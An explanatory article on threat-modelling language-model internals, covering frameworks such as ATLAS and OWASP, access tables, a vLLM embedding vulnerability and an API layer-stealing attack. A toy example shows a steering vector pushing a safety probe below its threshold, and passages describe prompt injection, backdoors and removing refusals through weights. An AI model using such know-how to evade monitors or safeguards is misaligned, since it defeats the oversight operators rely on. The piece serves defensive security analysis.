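# Whether AI Security Threat Models Should Treat Model Internals as an Attack Surface

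## Model internals and threat models: the basic terms

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, and by what routes. Security teams usually write one while they design a product and revise it as the product changes. If the product contains a large language model, the team can describe the model as a single component that takes in text and produces text, or it can list the model's internal parts, which an attacker might read or alter and where a defender might notice an attack.

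Model internals consist of the weights and the internal state. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model computes. They stay the same from one request to the next, while the internal state changes with each request.

### One request, from text to text

Suppose a user types "Is this invoice genuine?" into a company's assistant. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) learned during training. It works only on vectors from then until the output.

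The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "genuine" can pick up something from "invoice". A small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models compute, write the work of layer ℓ as an addition:

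h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the value entering layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is that value plus the output of attention. Each layer adds to a running total that later layers can use. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for a particular input.

At each position, attention multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again.

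After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token (say "Yes"), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one. When the answer is complete, the tokeniser turns the chosen tokens back into text.

| Stage | What exists there | Does a text-only user see it? |
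|---|---|---|
| Input text | The user's words, plus any instructions the company adds | Their own words, yes |
| Tokens | Vocabulary numbers | No |
| Embeddings | One vector per token | No |
| Activations | Vectors at every layer and position | No |
| KV cache | Keys and values for earlier tokens | No |
| Logits | One score per possible next token | No, although some services return probabilities |
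| Output text | The answer | Yes |

The model uses its weights at every step from the embeddings to the logits, but a text-only user never sees them. All customers share the same weights, so anyone who alters them in a running service changes the service for everyone. Activations and cached keys and values are computed from one person's text and retain some information about it.

### The security vocabulary

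The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side of a system. In practice, it starts with a diagram. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), written for people who specify web standards, calls for one that shows the components and the data flows between them, with a dictionary that describes each one. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the next step, in which the team checks each element of the diagram against a standard list of threats, such as tampering, information disclosure or denial of service.

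That procedure matters a good deal for language models, because a team that works through a diagram asks about tampering only where it has drawn something to tamper with. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter that works through an example, shows the effect. Its first diagram covers a service that people reach only through an API, the interface by which other programs send requests, and there the model is one block. Its second diagram takes in the training and production environments, and now the weights appear, as a saved file on its way from an engineer's notebook to a web server. The chapter duly lists tampering with that file as a threat. Neither diagram has an element for activations or for a KV cache, so a team working from them would have no prompt to ask who can reach either. (Microsoft itself warns that going down a list can miss flaws that only thinking like an attacker will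 catch.)

Microsoft defines an asset as something of value in a system that needs protection, such as machine learning models, training data, credit card data or medical images. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could read from, write to or disrupt a system. NIST similarly defines it as the points where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" a system. A valuable asset can have almost no attack surface, for example when model weights are stored on a machine that only a small team can reach.

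A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or commands must be checked before they are relied on, such as the line between the public internet and a company's private network. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that the word "trust" confused some learners, and that the new edition of Adam Shostack's textbook shortens the term to "boundary". In the *AI Threats* example, the user's side has low trust, the API layer has medium trust, and the model and databases behind it have high trust, on the assumption that access to them stays limited to the right people and systems. If a threat model covers internals, analysts also check whether that assumption holds inside the high-trust zone.

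Security practitioners sort harm into three kinds, each defined by NIST. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information. A shared KV cache can break confidentiality. *HijackKV* (2026), a paper on attacks against cached keys and values, describes earlier work in which one customer of a shared service reconstructs what another customer typed. Integrity means guarding against improper modification. The same paper describes CacheTrap, an attack that flips bits in the cached values to make the model misclassify, without changing the prompt or the weights. The attack requires system-level access to the cache, which few people have.

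Availability means timely and reliable access to a service, and an attacker needs no special position to disrupt it. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list floods of prompts and very long inputs among the ways to exhaust a service's resources. Every extra token adds keys and values to the cache, so a long prompt takes up memory as well as computing time.

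### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to a model into levels. It defines them for outside auditors, but they apply equally well to attackers. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as embeddings, some activations or the probabilities used to pick the next token. White-box access lets someone see the weights and internal state. The paper also counts the ability to fine-tune the model as white-box access, meaning to train it further and so change its weights.

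A threat model should distinguish the ability to read a model's internals from the ability to change them. An engineer with a copy of the weights can study them without being able to change the copy that serves customers. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning allows for this distinction by listing "model control", the power to change a model's parameters, separately from "query access", the power to submit inputs and receive predictions.

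NIST also uses "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture, and its black-box attacker knows little or nothing. An attacker's knowledge of a system often doesn't match their access to it. Suppose a company runs a model whose weights anyone may download. An attacker can study their own copy with every tool available, find a prompt that defeats it, and type that prompt into the company's website. In terms of knowledge, this is close to a white-box attack, but the attacker only sends text across the company's trust boundary. Keeping the model secret does not rule this out, because NIST describes attacks that someone builds with full access to one model and then transfers to another. "Black-box access" therefore describes an attacker's access to the deployed system and is little guide to how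 well prepared they are.

Sources also draw the boundaries between access levels differently. For example, some services return probabilities along with the text. Casper and colleagues count this as grey-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats it as a separate level. NIST includes model confidences in query access. Because the labels vary, a threat model should state what an attacker receives and what they can change.

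*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several high-impact attacks on agents (models that act through software tools) work with black-box access, the lowest level. Its examples are tool abuse and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them. Lasting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present, often require more access. The paper attributes that access to suppliers, development partners and insiders with limited authority.

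### Reading and changing activations: a toy case

Talk of "reading" activations can sound mysterious, and the simplest tool for it is one line of arithmetic. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, w is a vector of the same length that sets how much each activation raises or lowers the score, and b is a constant added to the total. Developers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as activations from harmful and harmless requests. The probe flags a request if its score is above a threshold.

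Take a model with only three activations at the chosen layer, and let w = (2, −1, 1), b = −1 and the threshold be 0. A request produces x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Then

w·x + b = (2 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.4) − 1 = 1.0

and the probe flags it. Now someone who can write to the model's memory adds a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. With (−0.5, 0, 0) the activations become (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. It no longer exceeds the threshold, although the user's text has not changed by a letter. The same vector of numbers can thus be read by one party and changed by another.

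Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and the method still works surprisingly often. Barez and colleagues attribute this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space. Measuring along that direction then shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction shifts the model's behaviour. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

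The toy case also shows that a single score can miss a large change in the activations. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the original activations leaves the score at 1.0, because 2 × 1 and −1 × 2 cancel out. A fall in the score does not prove that the model will behave differently either, since the model may also represent the same concept elsewhere. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about a probe for the concept "cat". Researchers build the probe from the contexts they thought of, so if they only collected examples of cats as pets, it may miss cats as a metaphor.

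An attacker who can only enter text can also influence x indirectly, because the model computes its activations from that text. Different wording produces different activations, and a patient attacker can try many wordings.

### Three questions and two positions

People who argue about internals and security are often asking different questions. One is whether the internals need protection from attackers who might copy the weights, read another customer's cache or alter activations in a running system. Another is whether to inspect a model's internals before using it, for instance to look for a backdoor in a model from an outside supplier. A third is whether defenders should monitor activations while the system runs, even when every realistic attacker can only send it text.

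The three answers can differ. A company that rents a model through an API has no weights to guard or inspect, and it can watch activations only if the provider offers that. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines faces all three decisions. Evidence for one decision also does not automatically apply to another. The attack that flips bits in a KV cache is a reason to guard the cache, but it does not show whether a probe would catch a prompt injection.

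One broad position is to treat the model as an opaque component and put security controls around it. Much of the reasoning comes from Natanzi and Tang, although their survey also covers threats to weights. The same text is harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, so on this view defenders should focus on permissions and data flows. Testing from outside also works on any model, whatever its inner workings, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. Supporters can also point to mixed results from inspecting model internals. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools that read activations were no better than transcripts alone at predicting a model's behavior.

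The other position includes model internals in the threat model. Its supporters point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs are relevant, and that tests without access to the internals have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors. Weights and caches are also data on machines that people administer, so on this view they need the same access rules and integrity checks as any other valuable data. Defenders can also check activations for signs of an attack before the model produces any output.

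## What security frameworks now say about model internals

Security teams rarely list threats from scratch. A team that starts from a public catalogue will miss whatever the catalogue leaves out unless someone on the team adds it. *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. *Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers break-ins to running AI systems. Both discuss protecting a model's weights in some detail. Neither has an entry for activations or the KV cache, though several of their entries cover closely related threats.

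### Access to a model in ATLAS

The July 2026 release of ATLAS sorts attacks into 16 tactics, the attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting in or stealing data. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving that goal, and a separate list gives 37 mitigations. Every entry has a code, such as AML.T0044, so people writing a threat model can specify exactly which attack they mean.

One of the tactics is AI Model Access, which MITRE describes as ranging from "full knowledge of the internals of the model" to access to the physical place where a system collects its data. An attacker may have to break into the machine that houses the model, or may reach it through a public API or a product built on it. Four techniques cover these routes, and only Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) concerns internals. An attacker with this access has complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters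 (the weights) and its class ontology (the list of categories it can output). The attacker may also take a copy of the model and use it to prepare and test attacks offline, where defenders are unlikely to notice.

That definition covers knowledge of the model and possession of a copy. A copy alone does not let an attacker read the internal state that the live service computes from other people's requests, or change that service. A threat model that cites AML.T0044 therefore covers theft of the weights and any attacks the thief prepares with them, but it needs separate entries for an attacker who can read the server's memory and one who can write to it.

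A copy of a model is worth stealing because it makes other attacks easier. According to MITRE, adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong) work best when the attacker optimises them with full access to the target. An attacker with only an API needs more queries, generally gets a weaker result, and may be monitored by the victim. These entries apply to predictive AI, the catalogue's term for systems such as classifiers. MITRE makes a similar distinction for language models in its entry on jailbreaks, and lists optimisation as viable both with and without the weights.

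### Tampering with a model

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced these grades in September 2025 as "technique maturity". Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated and Realized indicate progressively stronger evidence.

Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) is the main entry on tampering, and it has four sub-techniques:

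| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | The weights, directly or through further training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | The layers, or the steps before and after the model | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware | Code carried inside the model file | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Templates and settings that turn a request into the model's input | Demonstrated |

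Only malware has the top grade. Some saved-model formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when someone opens the file, so an attacker can use a model file like an infected attachment. The attacker is targeting the computer that loads the model, and the weights themselves may be sound.

MITRE added the entry on prompt construction at the end of July 2026. A single GGUF file can hold both the weights and the template that wraps each user's request. An attacker who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every request without changing the weights. A team that compares only the weights with a trusted copy would miss the edit, so the comparison has to cover the whole file.

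MITRE's description of architecture changes comes closest to covering the model's internal state. It describes an attacker who inserts a small network of their own into the model's computation as a backdoor. That network would work on activations while the model runs, and an attacker could insert a steering vector the same way, as a constant added after some layer. But the main entry is about changing a "model artifact or its bundled components", which means something saved. An attacker who writes to the memory of a running server changes no artifact, so CacheTrap, the attack that flips bits in cached values, doesn't clearly fit any entry in the catalogue.

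In its entry on jailbreaks, MITRE does cite research on activations. It notes that an attacker with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, editing it or adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, one of the references, describes a direction in activation space, but MITRE cites it for fine-tuning that reduces refusals, so the entry presents the threat to threat modellers as altered weights.

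### Defences in ATLAS and D3FEND

MITRE's ATLAS recommends many ways to protect weights, including access controls on model registries and production models, encryption, digital signatures and limits on the release of model checkpoints (saved copies of a model). It also recommends verifying the checksum of every AI artifact. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. ATLAS further suggests serving models from the cloud, because a model on a customer's device is easier for an attacker to access.

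A matching checksum shows that nobody has altered a model file since the checksum was computed. It does not detect a backdoor that was already in the file, which matters for models from outside suppliers. MITRE's Validate AI Model mitigation covers this case and includes testing for backdoor triggers, but the entry does not specify whether testers should examine the model's internals or only observe its behaviour.

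The catalogue covers monitoring a model in use only from the outside. The mitigation on logging covers inputs and outputs and, for agents, "the intermediate steps of agentic actions and decisions", along with data access and tool use. Those steps are what an agent does between receiving a task and finishing it, not the model's activations. MITRE also recommends guardrails, which are controls placed between users, tools and models. They may use fixed rules, classifiers or a second model as reviewer. A probe is also a classifier, so a team could reasonably count one as a guardrail, but all the examples in the entry check the model's inputs, its outputs or an agent's planned actions.

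Searching the file for the relevant words can return misleading hits. In the tactics, techniques and mitigations, the noun "activation" refers to events that trigger an agent, such as an incoming email, and "cache" refers to operating-system caches from which an attacker can steal passwords. "Hidden state" and "interpretability" do not appear there.

Some entries can still do useful work for the internal state, if a team is prepared to stretch them:

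- AI Artifact Collection is about attackers who gather models, datasets and "other telemetry data produced when interacting with a model". If a company stores activations in order to monitor them, the stored copies arguably count. A team that adds activation monitoring should therefore list the logs as a new asset.
- Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption calls for caps on memory, input size and context length. It never mentions the KV cache, but the same caps stop one user from filling it.
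- Memory Hardening protects what an agent keeps between sessions, such as saved preferences and conversation summaries. This is stored text, not internal state in the sense of activations and cache. But its controls (authorising each read and write by user, customer and session, setting rules for deletion, auditing access) would suit a KV cache shared between customers equally well.
- Predictive AI Output Obfuscation advises withholding or rounding confidence scores, logits and embeddings, so that outsiders find it harder to copy a model. As the name indicates, MITRE wrote it for predictive systems. A team whose language model returns probabilities has to decide for itself whether the advice carries over.

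MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links attacks to defences through the digital artifacts they have in common, such as files. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, the D3FEND page for AML.T0044, repeats the ATLAS definition and notes that no artifacts are defined for the technique "(yet)", with an invitation to contribute some. Because the entry is unfilled, the page shows no defences, and a team that relies on D3FEND to find countermeasures will find none there. Defences do exist, however, and ATLAS itself lists encryption and access control for models.

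### OWASP on attacks against a running model

The OWASP AI Exchange chapter covers conventional attacks with consequences specific to AI. It starts from the live system, unlike the ATLAS entry on tampering. In what OWASP calls direct runtime model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters inside the running system or interferes with the logic that handles its inputs and outputs. OWASP recommends protecting stored parameters with access control, checksums and encryption. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, can also help.

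A companion entry, direct runtime model leak, covers theft of the parameters from a live system. According to OWASP, a competitor may want the parameters for their intellectual property, and an attacker may want a copy to practise on without the rate limits and detection that protect the real service. The entry lists memory among the places where a thief might find the parameters. This is helpful because a team that works through the entry has to ask who can read the server's memory, which usually also holds cached keys and values.

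The same entry includes side-channel attacks, in which someone learns about a computation from its physical traces, such as response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. These attacks can reveal "specific details about the model's behaviour or internal state". OWASP does not define internal state, and most of its examples are facts about the model, such as its structure or particular parameter values. One example, the type of data the model processes, is closer to information about users. As countermeasures, OWASP suggests random delays or noise, physical shielding and, again, trusted execution environments.

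OWASP exempts publicly available models from its leak threat because nobody needs to steal them. That makes sense for weights, but not for data in memory. When a law firm runs a public model on its own servers, for example, the cache may hold keys and values computed from a client's contract. If the firm skips the whole entry because the model is public, it also loses its only reminder to check what is in memory.

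OWASP's entry on input data leaks closes part of that gap. Prompts can be sensitive, and OWASP points out that a model has to process them unencrypted. It calls for protecting the data in storage and in transit, and ideally not retaining it at all. A cache kept after the request ends is a form of retention, and a company that promises not to keep prompts could easily overlook it.

OWASP's most useful passage for internal state warns that attackers can turn stored document vectors back into text. These vectors are separate from the model's internal state. Many AI applications use them to find relevant documents to add to the prompt, and usually store them in a dedicated database. Reported attacks range from recovering about 50–70% of the words from sentence vectors to reconstructing 92% of short inputs exactly. More recent attacks don't require training a model specifically for the encoder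 that produced the vectors. Adding noise to the vectors makes recovery harder but doesn't fully prevent it, and it also makes the document search worse.

If someone can reconstruct the source text from the embeddings in an exposed vector database, OWASP says the company should treat that text as exposed. It considers it wrong to rate such an incident as minor, as companies often do, because "only the embeddings leaked". Treating the text as exposed also affects whether the company must report a breach under rules such as Article 33 of the EU's data protection regulation. Backups of the vectors need the same protection as the original documents.

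The chapter does not extend its argument to the KV cache, but the argument applies there too, since the attack on shared caches showed that cached keys and values can also reveal the text behind them. The recovery rates do not apply to the cache, because they come from sentence embeddings and other short inputs. A threat modeller can still adopt the passage's default of giving derived numbers the same sensitivity as the text behind them until there is a reason to do otherwise.

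### Coverage compared

The table records only what the entries state. It does not count a control as covering the internal state just because a team could adapt the control to do so.

| Framework | Weights as an asset | Activations and cache as an asset | Activation monitoring as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, ATLAS, July 2026: tactics, techniques and mitigations | Yes. Entries on full access and on altering weights; access control, encryption and checksums as defences | No entry for either. "Telemetry data" could include stored activations | None. Logging covers inputs, outputs and agents' steps |
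| MITRE, D3FEND page for AML.T0044 | In the definition only, as "parameters" | Not mentioned | No defences of any kind listed |
| OWASP, AI Exchange, entries on poisoning and leaks of a running model | Yes. Tampering with and theft of live parameters; access control, checksums, encryption and trusted execution environments | "Internal state" appears once, as something side channels may reveal | Not among the specific controls for these two threats |

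In NIST's taxonomy, "model control" extends only to parameters, so it does not cover someone who alters only cached values.

Academic surveys do not fill the gap either. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences, selected from 2,217 search results. It defines an LLM system as a set of software components, including a user interface, APIs, databases and the model. Its comparison with more than twenty earlier surveys sorts the targets of attacks into language models, systems and agents built on them, databases and the supply chain, with no category for internal state. This is weaker evidence than a missing entry in ATLAS, because an attack on a cache could still be classed under language models, and the review's search terms included side channels and backdoors. Still, the comparison's headings do not help a reader find work on activations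 or caches.

### Why weights get more attention

Neither MITRE nor OWASP gives a reason for the difference in these entries, so any explanation is interpretation. The most plausible one is that a file of weights resembles the assets that security teams already protect. It has an owner, a location and a version, and it should stay the same until someone deliberately replaces it. OWASP implies this when it recommends "traditional conventional security controls" for stored parameters. Activations, by contrast, have no approved version to compare them with. The KV cache falls between the two, because its entries stay fixed once computed and software could in principle check that nobody has altered them.

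A preference among catalogues for attacks seen in practice is at best a partial explanation for the absence of KV cache attacks from ATLAS. The Feasible grade is meant for techniques with research evidence behind them, and MITRE gives it to tampering with the hardware supply chain and to inferring whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Published attacks on KV caches would seem to meet the same standard, so a rule against academic work cannot explain their absence.

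Who contributes to ATLAS may matter more. MITRE and the security company Zenity developed the techniques added in September 2025, which dealt with AI agents, and a user submitted that month's new case study. The catalogue had 26 mitigations then and has 37 now. Eight of the eleven additions concern agents' permissions, tools and memory, and human approval of their actions. The other three are deepfake detection, red teaming and limits on resource use. ATLAS has thus grown quickly since 2025 in the areas where contributors were active, and nobody seems to have submitted a technique involving a model's internal state.

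Some of the wording is also old. MITRE created the entry for Full AI Model Access in May 2021, and "class ontology" is a term for image classifiers and malware detectors. These systems generally process each input separately and have no KV cache to attack. The entry now applies to generative and agentic AI as well, but its definition still describes a model as a fixed object that an attacker either knows or doesn't.

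If these explanations are roughly right, the missing entries are weak evidence about how dangerous an attack on the internal state would be. A team should not drop such an attack from its threat model just because ATLAS has no code for it, nor assume that the catalogue has overlooked something serious. Teams can raise the matter under ATLAS's red-teaming mitigation, added in July 2026, which calls for a diagram of the system's components, trust boundaries and data flows, including "training- and inference-time access points". On a server that runs a language model, those points include the process that computes the activations and the memory that holds the cache, and the team can record who can reach each one.

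## Finding out who can read or change a model's internal state

A team can't judge a threat to a model's internal state until it knows who could carry it out. The simplest way to find out is to draw a grid with a row for each party that interacts with the system and a column for each of six things the model handles during a request: the prompt, the embeddings, the logits, the activations, the KV cache and the weights. For each cell, the team asks whether the party can read the item and whether it can change it.

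Besides a yes or no, each entry in the grid should include whose data the access covers, since every customer can read their own prompts. It should also include what the answer depends on, such as a setting, a software version or a promise in a contract, because any of these may change after the team has finished. Some parties cannot read an item but can infer part of it from what they can see, such as response times. The grid should have a separate mark for inference so that these cases are not recorded as "no".

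### Listing the parties

Published lists of attackers are a reasonable start. Natanzi and Tang describe seven types. At one end is someone who can only send prompts, and at the other is an insider or operator. They also point out that one attacker can move between categories. A person might begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a web page, wait for an agent to retrieve it, and use the agent's reaction to gain more access. The insider they describe can reach logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. A team that uses this description should add the memory of the serving machines, which it omits.

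Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, study fully transparent models, whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the training pipeline. They sort adversaries into four classes:

- An inference-time adversary influences the model only through its inputs. This includes people who jailbreak a model and people who plant instructions in content that it will process for someone else.
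- An external model poisoner has no access to the development pipeline. They post poisoned data where developers are likely to collect it, or pass off an altered copy of the weights as the original.
- A malicious insider works for the developer and tampers with the data, the training code or the weights, while trying to get past the organisation's own controls.
- A malicious model developer is the organisation itself, which ships or serves a different model from the one users expect.

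The four classes correspond to the malicious user, supply-chain attacker, insider and vendor of ordinary software security. They work well for the paper's question of whether openness makes a model safer, but they leave gaps in an access table because three of the four concern how a model is made and distributed. There is no separate class for a company that hosts someone else's model, an intruder on the server, or a customer who shares hardware with other customers.

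A team can trace a request through its own system and list who sends it, whose machines it crosses, who administers those machines and whose code runs on them. The list should include plugin authors, who are easy to forget. *Security*, the guide for vLLM, a program that runs language models, warns that a plugin can add routes that reach the engine directly, and it tells operators to treat any plugin as part of the server's trusted code.

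### The access table

The table below covers six common parties. R means the party can read the item, W means they can change it, and "infer" means they can work out part of it. "Own" limits the access to the party's own requests.

| Party | Prompt | Embeddings | Logits | Activations | KV cache | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only API customer | R, W: own | None. W: own, if the server accepts embeddings | None. R, W: own, in part, if the API offers probabilities and logit bias | None | None | None. R if the weights are public |
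| Tenant on shared serving hardware | R, W: own. Infer others', if customers share a cache | As for the API customer | As for the API customer | None | Infer others', if shared | As for the API customer. Infer layer sizes |
| Company hosting open weights | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: its own copy |
| Third-party host | R, W: all, unless hardware isolation prevents it | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
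| Insider | Often R, through logs | Only with rights on the server | Only with rights on the server | Only with rights on the server, or R through monitoring logs | Only with rights on the server | R or W, if their role covers model files |
| Intruder who controls the server | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: all | R, W: the running copy |

The table counts only direct access, where someone supplies or alters the numbers themselves. It leaves out the indirect influence that every customer's text has on what the model computes. The logit bias setting counts as direct access, though few people would think of it that way. It lets a customer write to the logits by adding a number of their choosing to the scores of particular tokens.

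The company hosting open weights is usually the one drawing up the threat model. The table lists its access as an upper limit, because anyone who takes over its accounts or machines gains some of that access. To users, the company is also a potential attacker, as is a third-party host, such as a cloud company that runs the model for a customer. The host may have promised never to look at the cache, but the table should record what it is able to do, with the promise noted beside it. Running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected processor area that OWASP recommends, can change what the host is able to do.

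To fill in the host's row, a company that rents a model has to ask the host whether customers share a cache, how long cached data remains after a request, who can log in to the serving machines, and whether anyone stores activations. "We don't know" is an acceptable entry for a first draft.

A team applying the insider row to real people needs to split it, because a single row would either exaggerate some insiders' access or understate others'. A support worker may be able to read conversations in the logs and have no other access. An engineer may be able to publish a new version of the weights without being able to log in to the production machines. An administrator who can log in may be able to inspect the memory of the serving process, and so have the access described in every column.

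### Checking the entries against the serving software

Many entries depend on how the operator configured the software, and the defaults can surprise people. An operator of vLLM can require an API key, but the key protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes, such as /v1. Without requiring the key, the server also answers requests to /pause, which stops the service, and /update_weights, which can change the model's behaviour. If the operator exposes the whole server to the internet, a stranger could therefore have a W in the weights column. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front that lets through only requests on an approved list.

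Other routes exist only if the operator enables them. If two settings are on, a request can load an adapter that changes how the model behaves. According to the guide, untrusted customers should not have this ability. A development mode, which operators should never enable in production, lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. An optional second interface, on its own port, has no authentication or encryption. Anyone who can reach it can pause the engine or start a weight update that the operator has configured.

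Large deployments spread one model over several machines, which may send KV cache data to one another. According to the vLLM guide, all communication between the machines is insecure by default, including cache transfers, and the operator has to put the machines on an isolated network. Someone who has broken into that network may therefore be able to read cached data without controlling the server. A team with such a deployment should add a row for this attacker.

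The documentation is a starting point for finding out who can read or change a model's internal state, but testing access gives a better answer. A tester can send a request to each sensitive address from an ordinary customer account and see which addresses respond. They can repeat the test from a machine on the internal network, and again after every upgrade, because a new version may add an interface.

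### CVE-2025-62164: an API that accepted embeddings

A vLLM server normally computes embeddings from the customer's text. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an alternative in which the customer sends the embeddings directly, as a tensor (an array of numbers) with one row per token and one column per entry in the model's embedding vectors. The vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary, so a customer can supply inputs that no text would produce.

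Operators have reasons to accept prompts as embeddings instead of text. NVIDIA, whose serving product offers this feature, mentions storing the embeddings of frequent prompts, using specialised embedding models, and protecting confidential text by sending only its embeddings. But sending embeddings may not keep the text confidential. If the vectors come straight from the model's lookup table, anyone who has the table can match each vector to its token and read the prompt.

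NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, reports that the server loaded these tensors "without sufficient validation". An attacker could corrupt memory, crash the server and potentially run code on it. The flaw affected version 0.10.2 and later versions before 0.11.1.

The problem lay in sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the nonzero entries and their positions, along with the overall shape. To use one, the software reserves memory for the full shape and writes each value at its position. Suppose a tensor's shape has room for 8 numbers, but the tensor lists a value for position 5,000. Unless something checks the position, the software writes that value far beyond the reserved space, in memory that may belong to something else. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to handle tensors, has a check for this, but it was off by default.

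OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the code. The code decoded the customer's data, loaded it in PyTorch's restricted mode, checked that the result was a tensor with an accepted number type, and converted it to full form. None of these steps checked the positions. The advisory credits the discovery to Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team, and warns that any user with API access could exploit the flaw.

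OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The score reflects a simple attack that works over the network, needs only low privileges and no action by anyone else, and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An ordinary API account, the first row of the table, can provide those privileges.

In January 2026, vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026) acknowledged that the first fix had only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so operators who turned them back on could still suffer crashes. The advisory names 0.13.0 as the version that fixes the cause. For a while, then, a threat model had to record both the version and the setting, because "patched in 0.11.1" would have been wrong for anyone who used the feature.

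Another vLLM advisory traces a related gap in the handling of image embeddings back to version 0.5.5. The server checked how many dimensions a tensor had but not its full shape, so a tensor of the wrong width could crash the engine. The current security guide adds a size limit for text, image, audio and video embeddings, because a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that expands to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM's documentation still tells operators to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users.

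The main lesson for threat modellers is that an ordinary customer interface can accept internal representations directly. A diagram with a single arrow labelled "prompt" would omit this, and a filter that reads only text could not check these inputs. The case also shows how an attacker can move between rows of the table, since a customer who ran code in the serving process would have gone from the top row to the bottom, gaining access to other people's activations and cached data along the way.

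The flaw did its damage while the server was unpacking the data, before the model had processed anything, so it is not evidence that anyone can manipulate a model's reasoning through embeddings. A similar mistake in a program that handles photographs would be just as dangerous. Whether well-formed embeddings can steer a model is a separate question, and fully patching the flaw would not change the answer.

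### Recovering a layer through an ordinary API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of several OpenAI models by querying the public API. Their attack used only the answers that a paying customer receives, without a break-in or timing measurements.

The attack uses the model's last step, which produces the logits:

logits = W · g(p)

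Here g(p) is the final vector for prompt p, with h entries, and W is the last weight matrix, with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. l is much larger than h. One family of models the paper mentions has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 entries. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W.

A small example shows why this reveals the size. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the final vectors have two entries, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, 2, 1). A prompt whose final vector is (1, 0) produces the first column as its logits, and one with (0, 1) produces the second. A third prompt, with (1, 2), produces (1, 2, 4, 5, 5), which is the first column plus twice the second. The attacker never sees the final vectors, but can observe that every later set of logits is a combination of the first two and conclude that h = 2. On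 a real model, the attacker sends more than h prompts and uses a standard matrix calculation to find the point after which new sets of logits are only combinations of earlier ones.

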